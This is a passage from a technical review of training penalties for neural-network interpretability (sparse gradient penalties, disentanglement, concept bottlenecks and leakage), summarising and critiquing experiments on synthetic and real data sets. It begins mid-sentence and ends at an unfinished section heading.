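where *W* contains the true weights. Reordering and rescaling keep the number of relevant features the same, but other mixtures can increase it. A penalty that limits the predictor to few features therefore reduces overfitting on disentangled features without excluding the correct answer. On entangled features it may exclude the correct answer and so introduce an error that more data will not remove.

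Lachapelle and colleagues then reversed the argument, using sparse predictors to learn disentangled features. They train one set of features for many tasks, each with its own linear predictor, and require every predictor to use no more features than the number of true factors its task needs. They proved that the best features under this requirement are disentangled, assuming unlimited data and tasks and several conditions on how the tasks and factors vary.

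The first condition concerns which factors the tasks use. For every factor, there must be tasks that don't use it and that together cover all the other factors. If every task that uses size also uses colour, and the reverse, both pairs of features give equally sparse predictors and nothing separates size from colour. The second condition concerns the weights. If all tasks that use size and colour simply added them, the sparsest predictors would replace both with the single mixed feature *a*. The weights must vary enough that no fixed mixture reduces the number of features needed in more than a negligible share of tasks.

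These conditions allow factors to be correlated, whereas penalties on covariance or dependence do not. The method needs labels for many tasks, but no one has to list or label the factors, so the features have no names.

Penalising the number of features a predictor uses leads to an intractable problem, so Lachapelle and colleagues instead penalise the sum of the lengths of the columns of *Ŵ*, which has one column per feature. A network could lower this sum by enlarging its features and shrinking the weights, so they also normalise the features. The penalty's strength is hard to choose because accuracy on held-out data doesn't indicate whether the features are the factors or a mixture of them.

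### When concepts occur together

Penalties for correlation and dependence give the wrong answer when real factors are correlated. Take two standard normal factors for how much aeroplane and how much sky a photograph contains, with a correlation of 0.8. Features that match them exactly have a total correlation of 0.51, while a suitable mixture has a total correlation of 0. The penalty thus favours the mixture. Forcing the features to be uncorrelated while keeping each as close as possible to its factor gives

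$$\text{sky feature}=1.49\times\text{sky}-0.75\times\text{aeroplane}$$

and the same formula with the roles reversed for the aeroplane feature. Two photographs with a sky value of 1 now get different sky features, about 0.75 if the aeroplane value is 1 and 2.24 if it is −1. A reader would think the second photograph contained much more sky. The feature's correlation with its factor is 0.89, and no two uncorrelated features can do better on average.

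Chen and colleagues acknowledge that full decorrelation may be too strong a requirement, since some concepts, such as aeroplanes and sky, tend to occur together. They suggest grouping concepts by topic and decorrelating only the groups. This would separate the topics, but features for concepts within a topic could still overlap.

A penalty on the angle between directions acts differently and can correct a distortion caused by correlated data. In photographs of celebrities, beards and neckties often appear together, mostly on men. Suppose a network represents them along perpendicular directions *u* and *v*, and their correlation is 0.6. Erogullari and colleagues started from concept vectors that follow the average change in activations when a concept is present. The necktie vector is then proportional to *v* + 0.6*u* and the beard vector to *u* + 0.6*v*, with a cosine of 0.88 between them.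 Adding the necktie vector to an image's activations would also add some of the beard direction *u*. The penalty pushes the two vectors apart, in this example towards the directions the network uses.

If the network's own directions are not perpendicular, the same penalty moves the vectors away from them. When Erogullari and colleagues separated all the vectors, the vectors kept most of their average ability to detect their concepts, but some concepts, such as pale skin, became easier to detect and others, such as youth, became harder. A very strong penalty sharply reduced the average ability. They therefore also proposed a version that weights chosen pairs more heavily than the rest.

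TANGOS (Jeffares et al.) penalises units whose attributions share inputs, so two units can follow different but correlated columns of a table without being penalised. However, the penalty also applies to interpretable quantities that need the same input. For example, body mass index depends on weight and height, and a drug's dose per kilogram depends on weight and total dose. TANGOS would penalise two units that computed these quantities, because both attributions include weight.

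Features that don't interact can still have overlapping effects on a network's output. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders to extract features from two trained language models, using sentences labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. Raising two features together had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, so the features didn't interact, but raising a single feature often changed several concepts. For example, one feature might raise the score for positive sentiment by 2 and the score for past tense by 1, while another raises them by 0.5 and 3. Raising both features then adds 2.5 and 4, the sum of their separate effects, even though each feature changes both concepts.

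Although these features weren't learned with a training penalty, the same problem can arise for features that are, because a penalty on one layer doesn't determine how later layers use its features. Mueller and colleagues suggest methods that optimise directly for independent effects. The intervention losses for concept models already penalise the results of changing a feature, but they need concept labels.

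## Experiments on data whose true factors are known

Researchers who generate their own data can compare a network's explanations with a known rule. They choose the factors, write the rule that turns factors into labels, and check whether the trained network's explanations include the same factors. Bird photographs don't allow this comparison, because nobody can write down the exact rule that connects the pixels to the bird's name. The comparison only makes sense if the network predicts well, because an accurate explanation of a network that never learned the rule won't match the rule.

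Generated data also help to distinguish a bad model from bad labels. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) reviewed 123 papers on concept models and found noisy, missing or subjective concept labels in all ten of the most used data sets. The bird photographs, which 72 of the papers use, have all three problems. Skirzyński and colleagues instead generate pictures of robots from nine known body parts, and a known rule determines each robot's type. They can then add labelling errors or blur a part.

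In their other benchmark, a model checks Sudoku boards using 27 concepts, one for each row, column and block. A board is valid only if every row, column and block is valid, so a model can judge individual concepts accurately and still make poor decisions about boards. If it judges each concept with 99% accuracy and its errors are independent, it wrongly rejects 1 − 0.99<sup>27</sup>, or about 24%, of valid boards.

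### Two features out of 49

Ross and colleagues tested their L1 gradient penalty on their artificial data, in which the label is the sign of the product of two features and the region determines which two. They drew all 49 features from a standard normal distribution and marked the region by adding 10 to one of six indicator features. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

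| Model | Penalty | Effective number of features | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | none | 32 | 0.498 |
| Linear | L1 on weights | 5 | 0.498 |
| Network | none | 8 | 0.943 |
| Network | L1 on weights | 5 | 0.961 |
| Network | L1 on input gradient | 2 | 0.994 |

The gradient penalty reduced the effective number of features to two, the number the rule uses, and made the network more accurate. The weight penalty shrank the weights more but left more features in each explanation.

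A low feature count proves little by itself. A linear model cannot represent the sign of a product, and both linear models did no better than chance, but the weight penalty still cut the explanations from 32 features to 5.

Even a correct two-feature explanation is incomplete here, because the prediction also depends on the region indicators, which determine which pair of features matters. Each indicator's two usual values are about 10 apart, and a small change in an indicator has almost no effect on the output, so its slope is close to zero and the explanation leaves it out.

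Ross and colleagues state that they designed these data to demonstrate their method. Only two features matter around any example, which matches the assumption behind the penalty, so the penalty mostly removes noise. The experiment shows that the penalty can find a locally sparse rule where one exists, but not how often real tasks have such a rule. The researchers report one number per model, without the spread over repeated training runs.

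### How much depends on the random seed

That spread can be large, as Locatello and colleagues found for methods that learn disentangled features without labels. They trained 12,600 models, all with the same architecture and ten latent features. The models covered six methods, six penalty strengths per method and seven sets of images. Each combination was run with 50 random seeds, which fix the random choices in training, such as the starting parameters. One of the image sets, dSprites, shows a square, ellipse or heart that varies in size, rotation and position. Three variants of it add random colours, noise or patches of Munch's *The Scream*.

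The researchers scored every model in six ways. One score, the mutual information gap, is the difference in how much information the two most informative latent features hold about a factor. If the first holds 80% of the information about size and the second holds 30%, the gap for size is 0.5.

On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variance in the scores, method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the remaining 41%. In many cases, a run with a good seed and a poor penalty strength scored higher than one with a bad seed and a good strength. No method was consistently best. Locatello and colleagues fixed the six strengths in advance, so other values might have suited some methods better.

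Training 50 models and keeping the best would make chance matter less, but all six scores require the true factors or a large number of labels for them. The researchers looked for substitutes that need no labels, such as the reconstruction error, and found no clear relation to the scores. They also tried choosing a method and strength on data with known factors and then using that setting with a new seed. The chosen setting did at least as well as a model picked at random in 80.7% of trials when the data set and the score stayed the same. This fell to 59.3% on a different data set and to 54.9%, barely better than chance, when the score changed too. A developer whose own data have no labels would have to choose the setting on a different data set, as in the two less successful tests.

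A stronger penalty can worsen the features that people examine. On the coloured shapes, the means of the codes generally became more correlated as the penalty increased, except with DIP-VAE-I.

Locatello and colleagues also tested the claim that a classifier needs fewer examples to learn from disentangled features. For each model, they divided a classifier's accuracy after 100 examples by its accuracy after 10,000. Models with higher disentanglement scores did not reliably have higher ratios. The researchers cautioned that their models were seldom well disentangled and that better disentangled ones might behave differently.

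Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020), in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, extended the study to more than 14,000 models and eight data sets and reached the same conclusions. They added that which models count as disentangled can depend on the score used. A later comparison, *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders* (2025), found that the effect of the seed depends on the method. FactorVAE and β-TCVAE gave similar scores from seed to seed, while the scores of β-VAE and DIP-VAE-II varied much more, especially on dSprites.

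*Towards Unsupervised Causal Representation Learning via Latent Additive Noise Model Causal Autoencoders* (2025) calls choosing a good model without labels "a significant open problem" and, on its synthetic data, uses the true factors to tune every model it compares.

### Recovering factors with a classifier

Zhou and Klindt tested how much easier class labels make the problem. They generated five factors, assigned each example to one of 100 classes, and used a fixed network to scramble the factors into five inputs. A second network learned to predict the class. They scored this network by matching each hidden unit with a different factor and averaging the correlations, so a score of 1 means every unit correlates perfectly with its factor.

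The experiments used two kinds of data, one with sparse non-negative factors and one with factors spread over a sphere, and two kinds of network, with and without a requirement that activations be non-negative. All four combinations recovered the factors up to a linear mixture. Only the combination of sparse data and non-negative activations gave one factor per unit, as the theorem predicts.

However, training was often slow, and the score reached 0.90 within a million updates in only 3 of 10 runs. A penalty on squared weights raised this to 7, then 9, then all 10 runs as the penalty grew stronger. Whether training found the network that the theorem describes thus depended largely on an ordinary regularizer.

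Zhou and Klindt then broke the theorem's assumptions one at a time, keeping the strongest weight penalty except where they removed it.

| Change | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.994 |
| Factors correlated within classes (0.5) | 0.968 |
| Gamma distribution instead of exponential | 0.990 |
| Log-normal distribution instead of exponential | 0.668 |
| Entropy of the factors differs strongly between classes | 0.662 |
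| The same, with an adjustable constant in each class score | 0.962 |
| Sign of each factor flipped with probability 0.1 | 0.770 |
| Sign of each factor flipped with probability 0.5 | 0.049 |
| Negative activations allowed | 0.968 |
| No penalty on weights | 0.829 |

Moderate correlation between the factors does little harm here, unlike with penalties on correlation. Whether the factors take both signs matters most. When factors are negative as often as positive, such as horizontal position measured from the centre of an image, the match between units and factors almost disappears. Banning negative activations hardly mattered once there was a weight penalty.

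Another experiment compressed 16 factors into 8 units. When the compression matrix was known, a decoder that searches for sparse solutions recovered the factors almost perfectly, while an ordinary linear decoder recovered about half of their variance. Zhou and Klindt also tested a method similar to a sparse autoencoder, using only the activations. It scored about 0.86 with one active factor per example and notably lower with two or three. In practice, researchers have only the activations, so the theorem's exact recovery becomes approximate even on data that satisfy its assumptions.

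### Measuring leakage

With known concepts, a researcher can also measure leakage. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, compare how much the unit's value *ĉ*<sub>i</sub> reveals about the answer *y* with how much the true concept *c*<sub>i</sub> does:

$$\mathrm{CTL}_i=\max\left(0,\;\frac{I(\hat c_i;y)-I(c_i;y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

*H*(*y*) is the entropy of the answer, so the score runs from 0 to 1. The unit that distinguished the two striped species would score 1. A companion score measures leakage between concepts in a similar way.

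Ordinary accuracy can fail to reveal leakage. On 3dshapes, a set of computer-generated scenes with six yes-or-no concepts, Parisini and colleagues trained one bottleneck model with a concept penalty of λ = 0.1 and another with λ = 0.01. Both predicted every concept and every class correctly. When they replaced every predicted concept value with the true one, class accuracy stayed at 100% for the first model but fell to about 33% for the second. The second model's concept units were on the correct side of the yes-or-no cut-off, but its final layer relied on their exact values. The leakage scores differed clearly between the two models.

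Across eight data sets, six of them artificial, the correlation between the task-leakage score and the accuracy lost through such corrections ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. The score is therefore a useful warning, but it can't replace testing the corrections.

Parisini and colleagues then varied the training to see what causes leakage:

- **Penalty strength.** Leakage fell as λ rose, but it never reached zero in models that pass on probabilities or log-odds. Above about λ = 10 it sometimes increased again, or the model failed to learn the task. On one artificial table, only three of five runs exceeded 90% accuracy at these strengths.
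- **Form of the concept values.** Models that pass on log-odds leaked more than models that pass on probabilities, even at their best λ.
- **Missing concepts.** Removing concepts that the task needs increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons, and a higher λ did not generally prevent this.
- **Final layer.** When the researchers changed the rule so that a linear final layer no longer fitted it, leakage rose in 7 of 9 comparisons.

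The last result is less certain for the artificial table, because a linear layer can express the changed rule. The rule amounts to "the third concept and at least one of the other two", which a linear layer can represent by giving the third concept a weight of 2 and the others a weight of 1, and answering yes when the total is above 2.5. Something else must therefore have raised leakage there. The two image data sets, where a linear layer trained on the true concepts reached only 81% and 86%, may provide better evidence.

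Unlike ordinary bottleneck models, concept embedding models replace each concept value with a pair of vectors computed from the image, one for "present" and one for "absent", and blend the two according to the concept's probability. Correcting a concept selects one of the vectors, but that vector can still carry any information from the image. In these models, stronger concept supervision increased leakage between concepts. Some also responded well to corrections despite heavy leakage, so the correction test that detects leakage in ordinary bottleneck models can miss it in these.

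*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a simpler test that works on ordinary photographs. It shuffles the concept labels among the images, so the labels carry no information about the image or its class, and retrains the model. If predictions depend only on the meaning of the concepts, accuracy should drop to chance, 10% for the ten classes of CIFAR-10. Any accuracy above chance is leakage. The paper's own model showed no sign of leakage, whereas an earlier design with continuous concept values leaked strongly. The test shows how much a design can leak, but a model trained on correct labels may leak less.

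### Fixing one concept in advance

Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, tried to fix the position of a single concept in the representation with very few labels and leave the rest free. Their autoencoder converts the red, green and blue values of a colour into a code of four or five numbers, scales the code to length 1 and reconstructs the colour from it.

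Two penalties arrange the codes. For a batch of *B* colours with codes *ẑ*, and a direction *v* that the researchers reserve for red, they are

$$\frac{1}{B(B-1)}\sum_{i\ne j}(\hat z_i\cdot\hat z_j)^{100}\qquad\text{and}\qquad 1-\hat z\cdot v$$

The left penalty keeps the codes of different colours apart. Because of the exponent, it affects only codes that are nearly parallel or nearly opposite. A cosine of 0.99 contributes 0.37, but a cosine of 0.9 contributes only 0.00003. This penalty separates examples, unlike the disentanglement penalties, which separate features. The right penalty applies only to colours labelled red and pulls their codes towards *v*, the first axis of the code.

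Training used about 83 labels in 96,064 draws, or 0.09%. This percentage makes the method look somewhat more label-efficient than it is, because the draws come from a grid of only 512 colours, so each colour appears about 188 times. Pure red alone receives around 15 labels.

The researchers tested two ways of removing red. While the network runs, suppression subtracts the part of a code that points along *v*, and leaves codes that point the opposite way unchanged. Ablation permanently sets the weights into and out of the first axis to zero. The table shows how much each method increased the squared reconstruction error, which started at 0.00 for all these colours.

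| Colour | Suppression, attraction only | Ablation, attraction only | Suppression, with repulsion | Ablation, with repulsion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| Cyan | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Lime, purple, black, grey, white | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

With attraction alone, ablation destroyed cyan as well as red, because the network had placed cyan, the opposite of red, at the other end of the same axis, and no penalty prevented this. Fraser and Wielopolski therefore added repulsion terms that push all colours off the red axis and away from the direction opposite to red. These terms need no labels. They are strong early in training, to clear the axis, and weaken later so that the attraction can bring red back. With them, ablation removed red and left cyan intact. The error on red was about 0.33, the same as a randomly chosen colour would give, so the network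 had lost red completely.

These results come from the best of 60 models for each design. The researchers chose the model in which the damage to each colour most closely followed that colour's similarity to red. Over all 60 runs, this fit (*R*²) averaged 0.95 for suppression and varied little, but for ablation it averaged 0.86 with a standard deviation of 0.15. Someone removing a less clear-cut concept from a larger network would have no similarity formula for finding the good runs.

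The networks also have only one or two hidden layers of 10 to 16 units on each side of the code. The code has more dimensions than the input, so training puts little pressure on concepts to share an axis. Fraser and Wielopolski adjusted the penalty strengths by hand during training and found no fixed strengths that worked. They expect that language would need a larger share of the data to be labelled, and that a large language model might route information around the anchored layer.

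### From generated data to natural data

Failures on generated data are more informative than successes. If a method can't reliably separate size from position in clean drawings of a single shape, there is little reason to trust it on photographs, although natural images could contain helpful structure that the drawings lack. A success may depend on the researchers having matched the penalty and the data, as in the 49-feature task. Locatello and colleagues noted that research on disentanglement relies largely on "toy-like" data sets.

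Natural data may not have a single correct set of factors. One person might describe a bird by wing length and body length, another by overall size and proportions, and both descriptions contain the same information. Zhou and Klindt call the existence of a true sparse process behind real data "perhaps a philosophical question".

For real networks, they used a proxy for the true factors, an automatic score for how interpretable a unit is. They predicted that units with high scores would have close counterparts in other networks. The prediction held for all twelve ordered pairs of four image networks and, more weakly, for three language models. In recordings from the brains of two macaques, the correlations were 0.16 and 0.14, and neither was statistically significant. Even the positive results don't show that the units follow true factors, because two networks trained on similar data could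 also learn the same mixture of factors.

The researchers also knew that a unit followed size or redness because they themselves had varied those properties. None of these experiments tested whether people can name a feature without knowing which properties were varied.

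## Accuracy and explanation quality on real data sets

On real data, where the true rule is unknown, researchers usually report a network's accuracy with and without the penalty, and how much the penalty changed the quantity it targets. The table gives the main results for the three families. The most recent are from *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shi, Yan and colleagues, 2026), which compares a concept bottleneck built on the image-and-text model CLIP with an ordinary linear classifier trained on CLIP's image vectors.

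| Data set | Penalty | Task result, without → with | Explanation measure, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis (hospital records) | L1 on gradients | AUC 0.708 → 0.827 | 35 → 20 effective features |
| Adult (census records) | L1 on gradients | AUC 0.905 → 0.910 | 35 → 9 effective features |
| Newsgroups (text) | L1 on gradients | AUC 0.900 → 0.820 | 4,167 → 35 effective features |
| MNIST (digits) | L1 on gradients | accuracy 99.3% → 99.1% | 408 → 166 effective features |
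| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | L1 on gradients | accuracy 80.9% → 79.3% | 1,472 → 1,432 effective features |
| Knee x-rays | joint bottleneck | grade error 0.441 → 0.418 | concept error 0.68 → 0.54 |
| CUB (birds) | joint bottleneck | species error 17.5% → 19.9% | concept error 9.3% → 3.1% |
| CUB (birds) | bottleneck on CLIP | accuracy 84.5% → 75.0% | 5 concepts per prediction |
| ImageNet (photographs) | bottleneck on CLIP | accuracy 83.9% → 81.9% | 5 concepts per prediction |
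| Places365 (scenes) | concept whitening | accuracy 54.5% → 53.9% | similarity between concepts 0.94 → 0.35 |

We can't use these numbers to rank the families, because the task, the network and the accuracy measure change from row to row. There is also no common scale for comparing, say, ten fewer features with a lower concept error. Each method has an advantage on its own explanation measure, since training optimises that measure or something close to it.

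### Fewer features per prediction

Ross and colleagues trained networks to predict which intensive-care patients with sepsis would die in hospital, using demographic data and readings from four-hour periods. Their L1 gradient penalty raised AUC from 0.708 to 0.827 and reduced the number of features needed for each explanation from 35 to 20, out of 47. Most of the gain in AUC came from reducing overfitting, and simpler methods worked almost as well, though their explanations needed more features. An ordinary L1 penalty on the weights gave an AUC of 0.816 with 27 features, and a linear model without any penalty gave 0.809 with 29.

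The sepsis networks also differed in how their slopes varied with laboratory values, which a feature count doesn't measure. Some laboratory values, such as blood potassium, are dangerous when either too low or too high, so a sensible risk model has a negative slope below the normal range and a positive slope above it. In the gradient-penalised network, the slopes for several laboratory values changed smoothly as the values moved outside their normal ranges. In the weight-penalised network, the slopes mostly kept the same sign, even where this made no clinical sense. Ross and colleagues judged this from plots of a few selected laboratory values.

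On the census data, where the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, the penalty cut the explanations from 35 features to 9 without lowering the AUC. But a linear model with an L1 penalty did about as well, with 10 features and an AUC of 0.905, so short explanations for this task don't require a neural network.

The newsgroup task shows a trade-off between short explanations and accuracy. The network uses which of 5,000 words an article contains to decide whether it comes from a forum on atheism or one on Christianity. Without a penalty, the average explanation had 4,167 effective features. Most of these must be words that the article doesn't contain, because a slope also describes the effect of adding a missing word. The gradient penalty reduced the list to 35 words, and AUC fell from 0.900 to 0.820. A penalty on the weights left 269 words, with an AUC of 0.862.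 Ross and colleagues concluded that sparsity is a poor assumption for these data, which is plausible because many different words can reveal a forum's subject. Even with 35 words, though, the network had a higher AUC than a linear model with 38 words, which reached 0.798.

Results on images were mixed. On handwritten digits, the penalty removed more than half of the effective features and lowered accuracy by 0.2 points. On CIFAR-10, it removed less than 3% of them and lowered accuracy by 1.6 points, although Ross and colleagues found that the maps looked more closely related to the pictures. Adversarial training makes gradients on CIFAR-10 much sparser, but it can reduce accuracy more, by about ten points in the 2026 experiments by Bhusal and colleagues.

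Ross and colleagues again do not report how much results vary between training runs, so a difference of one or two hundredths in AUC could be due to chance.

### Learning from a hundred patients

Erion and colleagues repeated their experiment 200 times. They used a health survey of 13,000 people to predict who would still be alive ten years later, based on 35 variables such as age, vital signs and laboratory measurements. Each time, they drew 100 people at random for training and another 100 for choosing the penalty strength, and tested the networks on everyone else. Sparsity should help most here, because a network with few examples and many inputs easily learns patterns that occur in the sample only by chance.

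Their Gini penalty on expected gradients gave more accurate networks than no penalty, an L1 penalty on the weights or an L1 penalty on gradients. The size of the advantage depends on the alternative. A paired *t*-statistic is the average difference between two methods divided by its standard error, so with 200 repetitions

$$\frac{\text{average difference}}{\text{standard deviation of the differences}}=\frac{t}{\sqrt{200}}$$

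Against an L1 penalty on all weights, *t* was 4.3, which makes the Gini penalty's average advantage about 0.3 standard deviations. If the differences are roughly normal, the Gini penalty would do better in about 62% of repetitions. That figure rises to about 90% against the L1 penalty on gradients (*t* = 18.3) and about 94% against no penalty (*t* = 22.2). The Gini penalty clearly did better than the gradient penalty here, but a developer who used the much simpler weight penalty would often have done as well.

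The Gini penalty on expected gradients did better than either a Gini penalty on ordinary gradients or an L1 penalty on expected gradients, so both parts of the method contributed. It also gave the sparsest networks, but this comparison is less fair because Erion and colleagues measured sparsity by the Gini coefficient of the expected gradients, which their penalty directly increases.

### Smooth and related attributions

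Erion and colleagues also tried a penalty that makes attributions smoother instead of sparser. It adds up the differences between the attributions of neighbouring pixels:

$$\sum_{i,j}|\varphi_{i+1,j}-\varphi_{i,j}|+|\varphi_{i,j+1}-\varphi_{i,j}|$$

On CIFAR-10, the penalty lowered accuracy from 93% to 85%, but the penalised network was more than twice as accurate as the unpenalised one on images with heavy random noise. In many examples, its maps also followed the object's shape better. The same penalty on ordinary gradients did not give this robustness to noise.

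The eight-point loss was partly a choice, because the researchers used the penalty strength that made attributions smoothest while keeping accuracy within 10% of the original. When they tightened the limit to 1%, they had to use a tenth of that strength. Accuracy was then 92.5%, but the network was only slightly more robust to noise than the unpenalised one. They also had little room to increase the penalty, because at ten times the strength they first chose, the network did no better than guessing.

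The ImageNet results come from fine-tuning an already trained network rather than training a new one. One pass through the data with the penalty lowered accuracy from 70.9% to 69.9%. About another fifth of a pass at double the penalty strength lowered it to 67.4%.

A penalty can also improve accuracy by adding knowledge that the training data lack. Erion and colleagues predicted drug response in leukaemia more accurately by using a penalty based on a map of gene interactions. The improvement disappeared when they replaced the map with a random one that had the same number of links, so it came from the biology in the map rather than from regularization in general. With the real map, the most important genes matched 155 known biological pathways, compared with 2 for the ordinary neural network.

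### Knee x-rays

Concept penalties have their strongest result on the knee x-rays. Radiologists use the ten concepts when they grade arthritis, so the list covers most of what the grade depends on. The joint model of Koh and colleagues predicted the grade, on a scale from 0 to 3, with a root mean square error of 0.418, compared with 0.441 for a standard network. The difference is small but several times larger than the variation between training runs.

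Most of this gain came from the extra labels, not the bottleneck. A multitask network, which has no bottleneck, reached 0.425 with the same labels. The labels can also reduce the number of training examples needed. A sequential bottleneck model trained on about a quarter of the x-rays was as accurate as a standard network trained on all of them.

Koh and colleagues also tested whether a linear probe could recover the concepts from a standard network after training. The best probe had an average concept error of 0.68, compared with about 0.53 for the sequential and independent bottleneck models. Even an accurate probe would not have let them correct individual concepts, because nobody knows how to change the network's activations so that only one concept changes.

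Correcting two concept values to match the radiologist's reduced the grade error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* and gave an independently trained label predictor the true values of all ten concepts, which reduced the error to 0.16.

Accurate predictions did not guarantee that correcting a model's concept values would help. When Koh and colleagues lowered λ from 1 to 0.01, replacing the concept values with the true ones slightly increased the error. Corrections also helped less when the label predictor was linear instead of a small network, although the two versions were about equally accurate beforehand. The researchers could not explain this.

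The x-ray labels may make these results look better than they are. Radiologists recorded most of the concepts only for people who had a knee graded 2 or higher at some point in the study. For everyone else, Koh and colleagues followed earlier work and set these concepts to zero, assuming that knees without arthritis don't show them. Some "true" concept values therefore come from the grade itself, so entering them reveals part of what the model has to predict.

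### One concept that carries the whole grade

Margeloiu and colleagues tested for leakage by retraining the x-ray models with a single concept in the bottleneck. One concept, such as a bone spur in one part of the knee, provides limited information about the overall grade. A predictor given the true value of one concept had an error between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept.

A model that estimates the concept from the x-ray and predicts the grade from that estimate alone should do about as well. The joint model did far better, with errors between 0.44 and 0.50, and at its best it matched the standard network, which has no concept labels. The unit named after one property therefore carried almost all the information about the grade that the network could extract. This happened at λ = 1, the strength that Koh and colleagues used.

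Sequential models also did slightly better than the predictor with true values for nine of the ten concepts, by up to 0.09, although Margeloiu and colleagues considered the two similar. The difference fits the finding by Mahinpei and colleagues that training the two parts separately doesn't prevent leakage.

### Birds labelled by species

On the bird photographs, the bottleneck reduced accuracy. The standard network misidentified 17.5% of the birds, the joint model 19.9% and the independent model 24.0%. The fairest comparison is with the multitask network, which had the same concept labels and misidentified 16.2%. Predicting the species from the concepts alone thus raised the joint model's error rate by 3.7 percentage points.

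The joint bottleneck model predicted the concepts with an average error of 3.1%, compared with 9.3% for a probe on the standard network. Both error rates make the predictions look better than they are, because most concepts are absent. Koh and colleagues put the ratio of present to absent concepts at about 1 to 9, so always answering "absent" would be wrong only about 10% of the time. They also reported the F1 score, which gives no credit for correctly predicted absences. The bottleneck models scored 0.92 and the probe 0.77, so the bottleneck models do predict the concepts better.

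A more basic problem is that these majority-vote labels describe species, not individual photographs. If most photographs of a species show bright red males, a brown female is labeled "red" too. Young birds without adult feathers and birds with a wing hidden behind a branch also get their species' labels. The x-ray labels, by contrast, can differ between two knees with the same grade.

Species-level labels make corrections look more useful than they would be in practice. A set of 112 yes-or-no values is more than enough to give each of 200 species its own pattern. When the experimenters replace a predicted value with the labeled one, they enter part of the correct species' pattern, whatever the bird in the photograph looks like. With enough corrections, the label predictor can identify the species from the pattern alone. Koh and colleagues called their results optimistic because the experiments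 assumed that experts never make mistakes and that all birds of a species have the same concepts. They did limit corrections to body parts visible in the photograph.

In this set-up, accuracy improved substantially only after several corrections. Each correction covered a group of related concepts, such as all possible wing colours. The experimenters chose the groups at random, so many were irrelevant to the given bird. Feeding probabilities instead of log-odds into a joint model's label predictor made corrections more effective, but raised the model's error from 19.9% to 22.4%.

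Koh and colleagues also tested how much the networks relied on the background. They cut each bird out of its photograph and pasted it onto a new scene, using one type of scene for each species in training and a different type in testing. The standard network misidentified 62.7% of the birds and the joint model 48.2%. Many species share a concept such as a black wing, so no single background predicts that concept during training. The bottleneck models still misidentified about half the birds, so they had not stopped using the background.

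### Which pixels affect a concept unit

A unit for wing pattern should depend on the wing. Margeloiu and colleagues tested this with three attribution methods, including integrated gradients, which compute how much each pixel contributed to a concept unit. They used photographs where the models had predicted the concept correctly. The "wing pattern" unit responded to the entire bird, the "bill shape" unit responded mainly to areas other than the bill, and the "leg colour" unit did not respond to the leg under any of the methods. Both the joint and the independent models had this problem, so joint training can't be the only cause.

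The species-level labels are a likely explanation, since they let a network predict leg colour from any feature that identifies the species. A bird's body is much larger than its legs, which may be only a few pixels wide or hidden in grass.

The evidence is limited to attribution maps for a few concepts and photographs, and Margeloiu and colleagues thought that existing attribution methods might be unsuited to concept bottlenecks. But the result shows that a model can have high concept accuracy even when a unit reacts to the wrong part of a bird, which is a serious defect for a reader who wants to know why the model answered "yellow legs".

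The researchers also measured whether the models gave concepts the same importance as a label predictor that receives the true concept values. They compared how much each species prediction was attributed to each concept, using *R*², which is 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.47 for the sequential model and 0.24 for the joint one. Treating a joint model's concept weights as facts about how to identify a species would often mislead a reader.

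### Concepts without human labels

Shi and colleagues used no human labels. A language model listed concepts for each class, and an object detector marked which of them appeared in each training image. A second bottleneck converts each class name into the same concepts, and the model picks the class whose concepts best match those of the image. CLIP stays fixed, so training changes only the two concept layers and a scaling factor.

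The detector is necessary because accuracy alone says little about models with thousands of concepts. An ordinary classifier multiplies an image vector φ by a matrix *W*. A bottleneck first computes concept values *W*<sub>C</sub>φ and then multiplies them by another matrix *W*<sub>F</sub>. If there are enough concepts, one can usually choose *W*<sub>F</sub> so that

$$W_F W_C\,\varphi\approx W\varphi$$

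even when *W*<sub>C</sub> contains random numbers. Such a model is as accurate as the ordinary classifier, but its concept names mean nothing. Researchers therefore limit how many concepts may contribute to a prediction, often to about five. Under this limit and with an older version of CLIP, one earlier design identified only 3.6% of the birds, while the model by Shi and colleagues identified 58.8% and the best earlier design 60.4%.

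With a stronger version of CLIP, the bottleneck lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 points over seven image data sets. The drop was smallest on CIFAR-10, at 0.5 points, and largest on the bird data set, at 9.5. On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, it was only 2.0 points. The drop thus seems to depend less on the number of classes than on how similar they are. Five concepts may be too few to distinguish two species of sparrow, even though they can easily distinguish a chainsaw from a teapot.

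Accuracy fell much further when the model had to recognise classes it had not been trained on. Shi and colleagues trained one model on general captioned images, with a list of 15,000 everyday concepts. It identified 36.3% of the birds, compared with 62.3% for plain CLIP. They suggested that the list lacks attributes that distinguish bird species.

Increasing the values of all concepts labeled as present raised accuracy from 76.5% to 83.2% on the birds and from 81.7% to 87.1% on ImageNet. On the birds, this corrected 61% of the errors but made 10% of the correct answers wrong, and larger increases did more damage. When the researchers assigned the labels to the wrong concepts, accuracy on the birds fell to 53.5%, so the improvement depended on which concepts they changed.

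These gains may have the same flaw as the earlier bird results. When labelling a training image, the detector looked only for concepts listed for the correct class. If Shi and colleagues labelled the test images the same way, a "present" label contains information about the correct class. Their test with wrongly assigned labels can't rule this out, because it removes that information as well.

### Separating concepts by whitening

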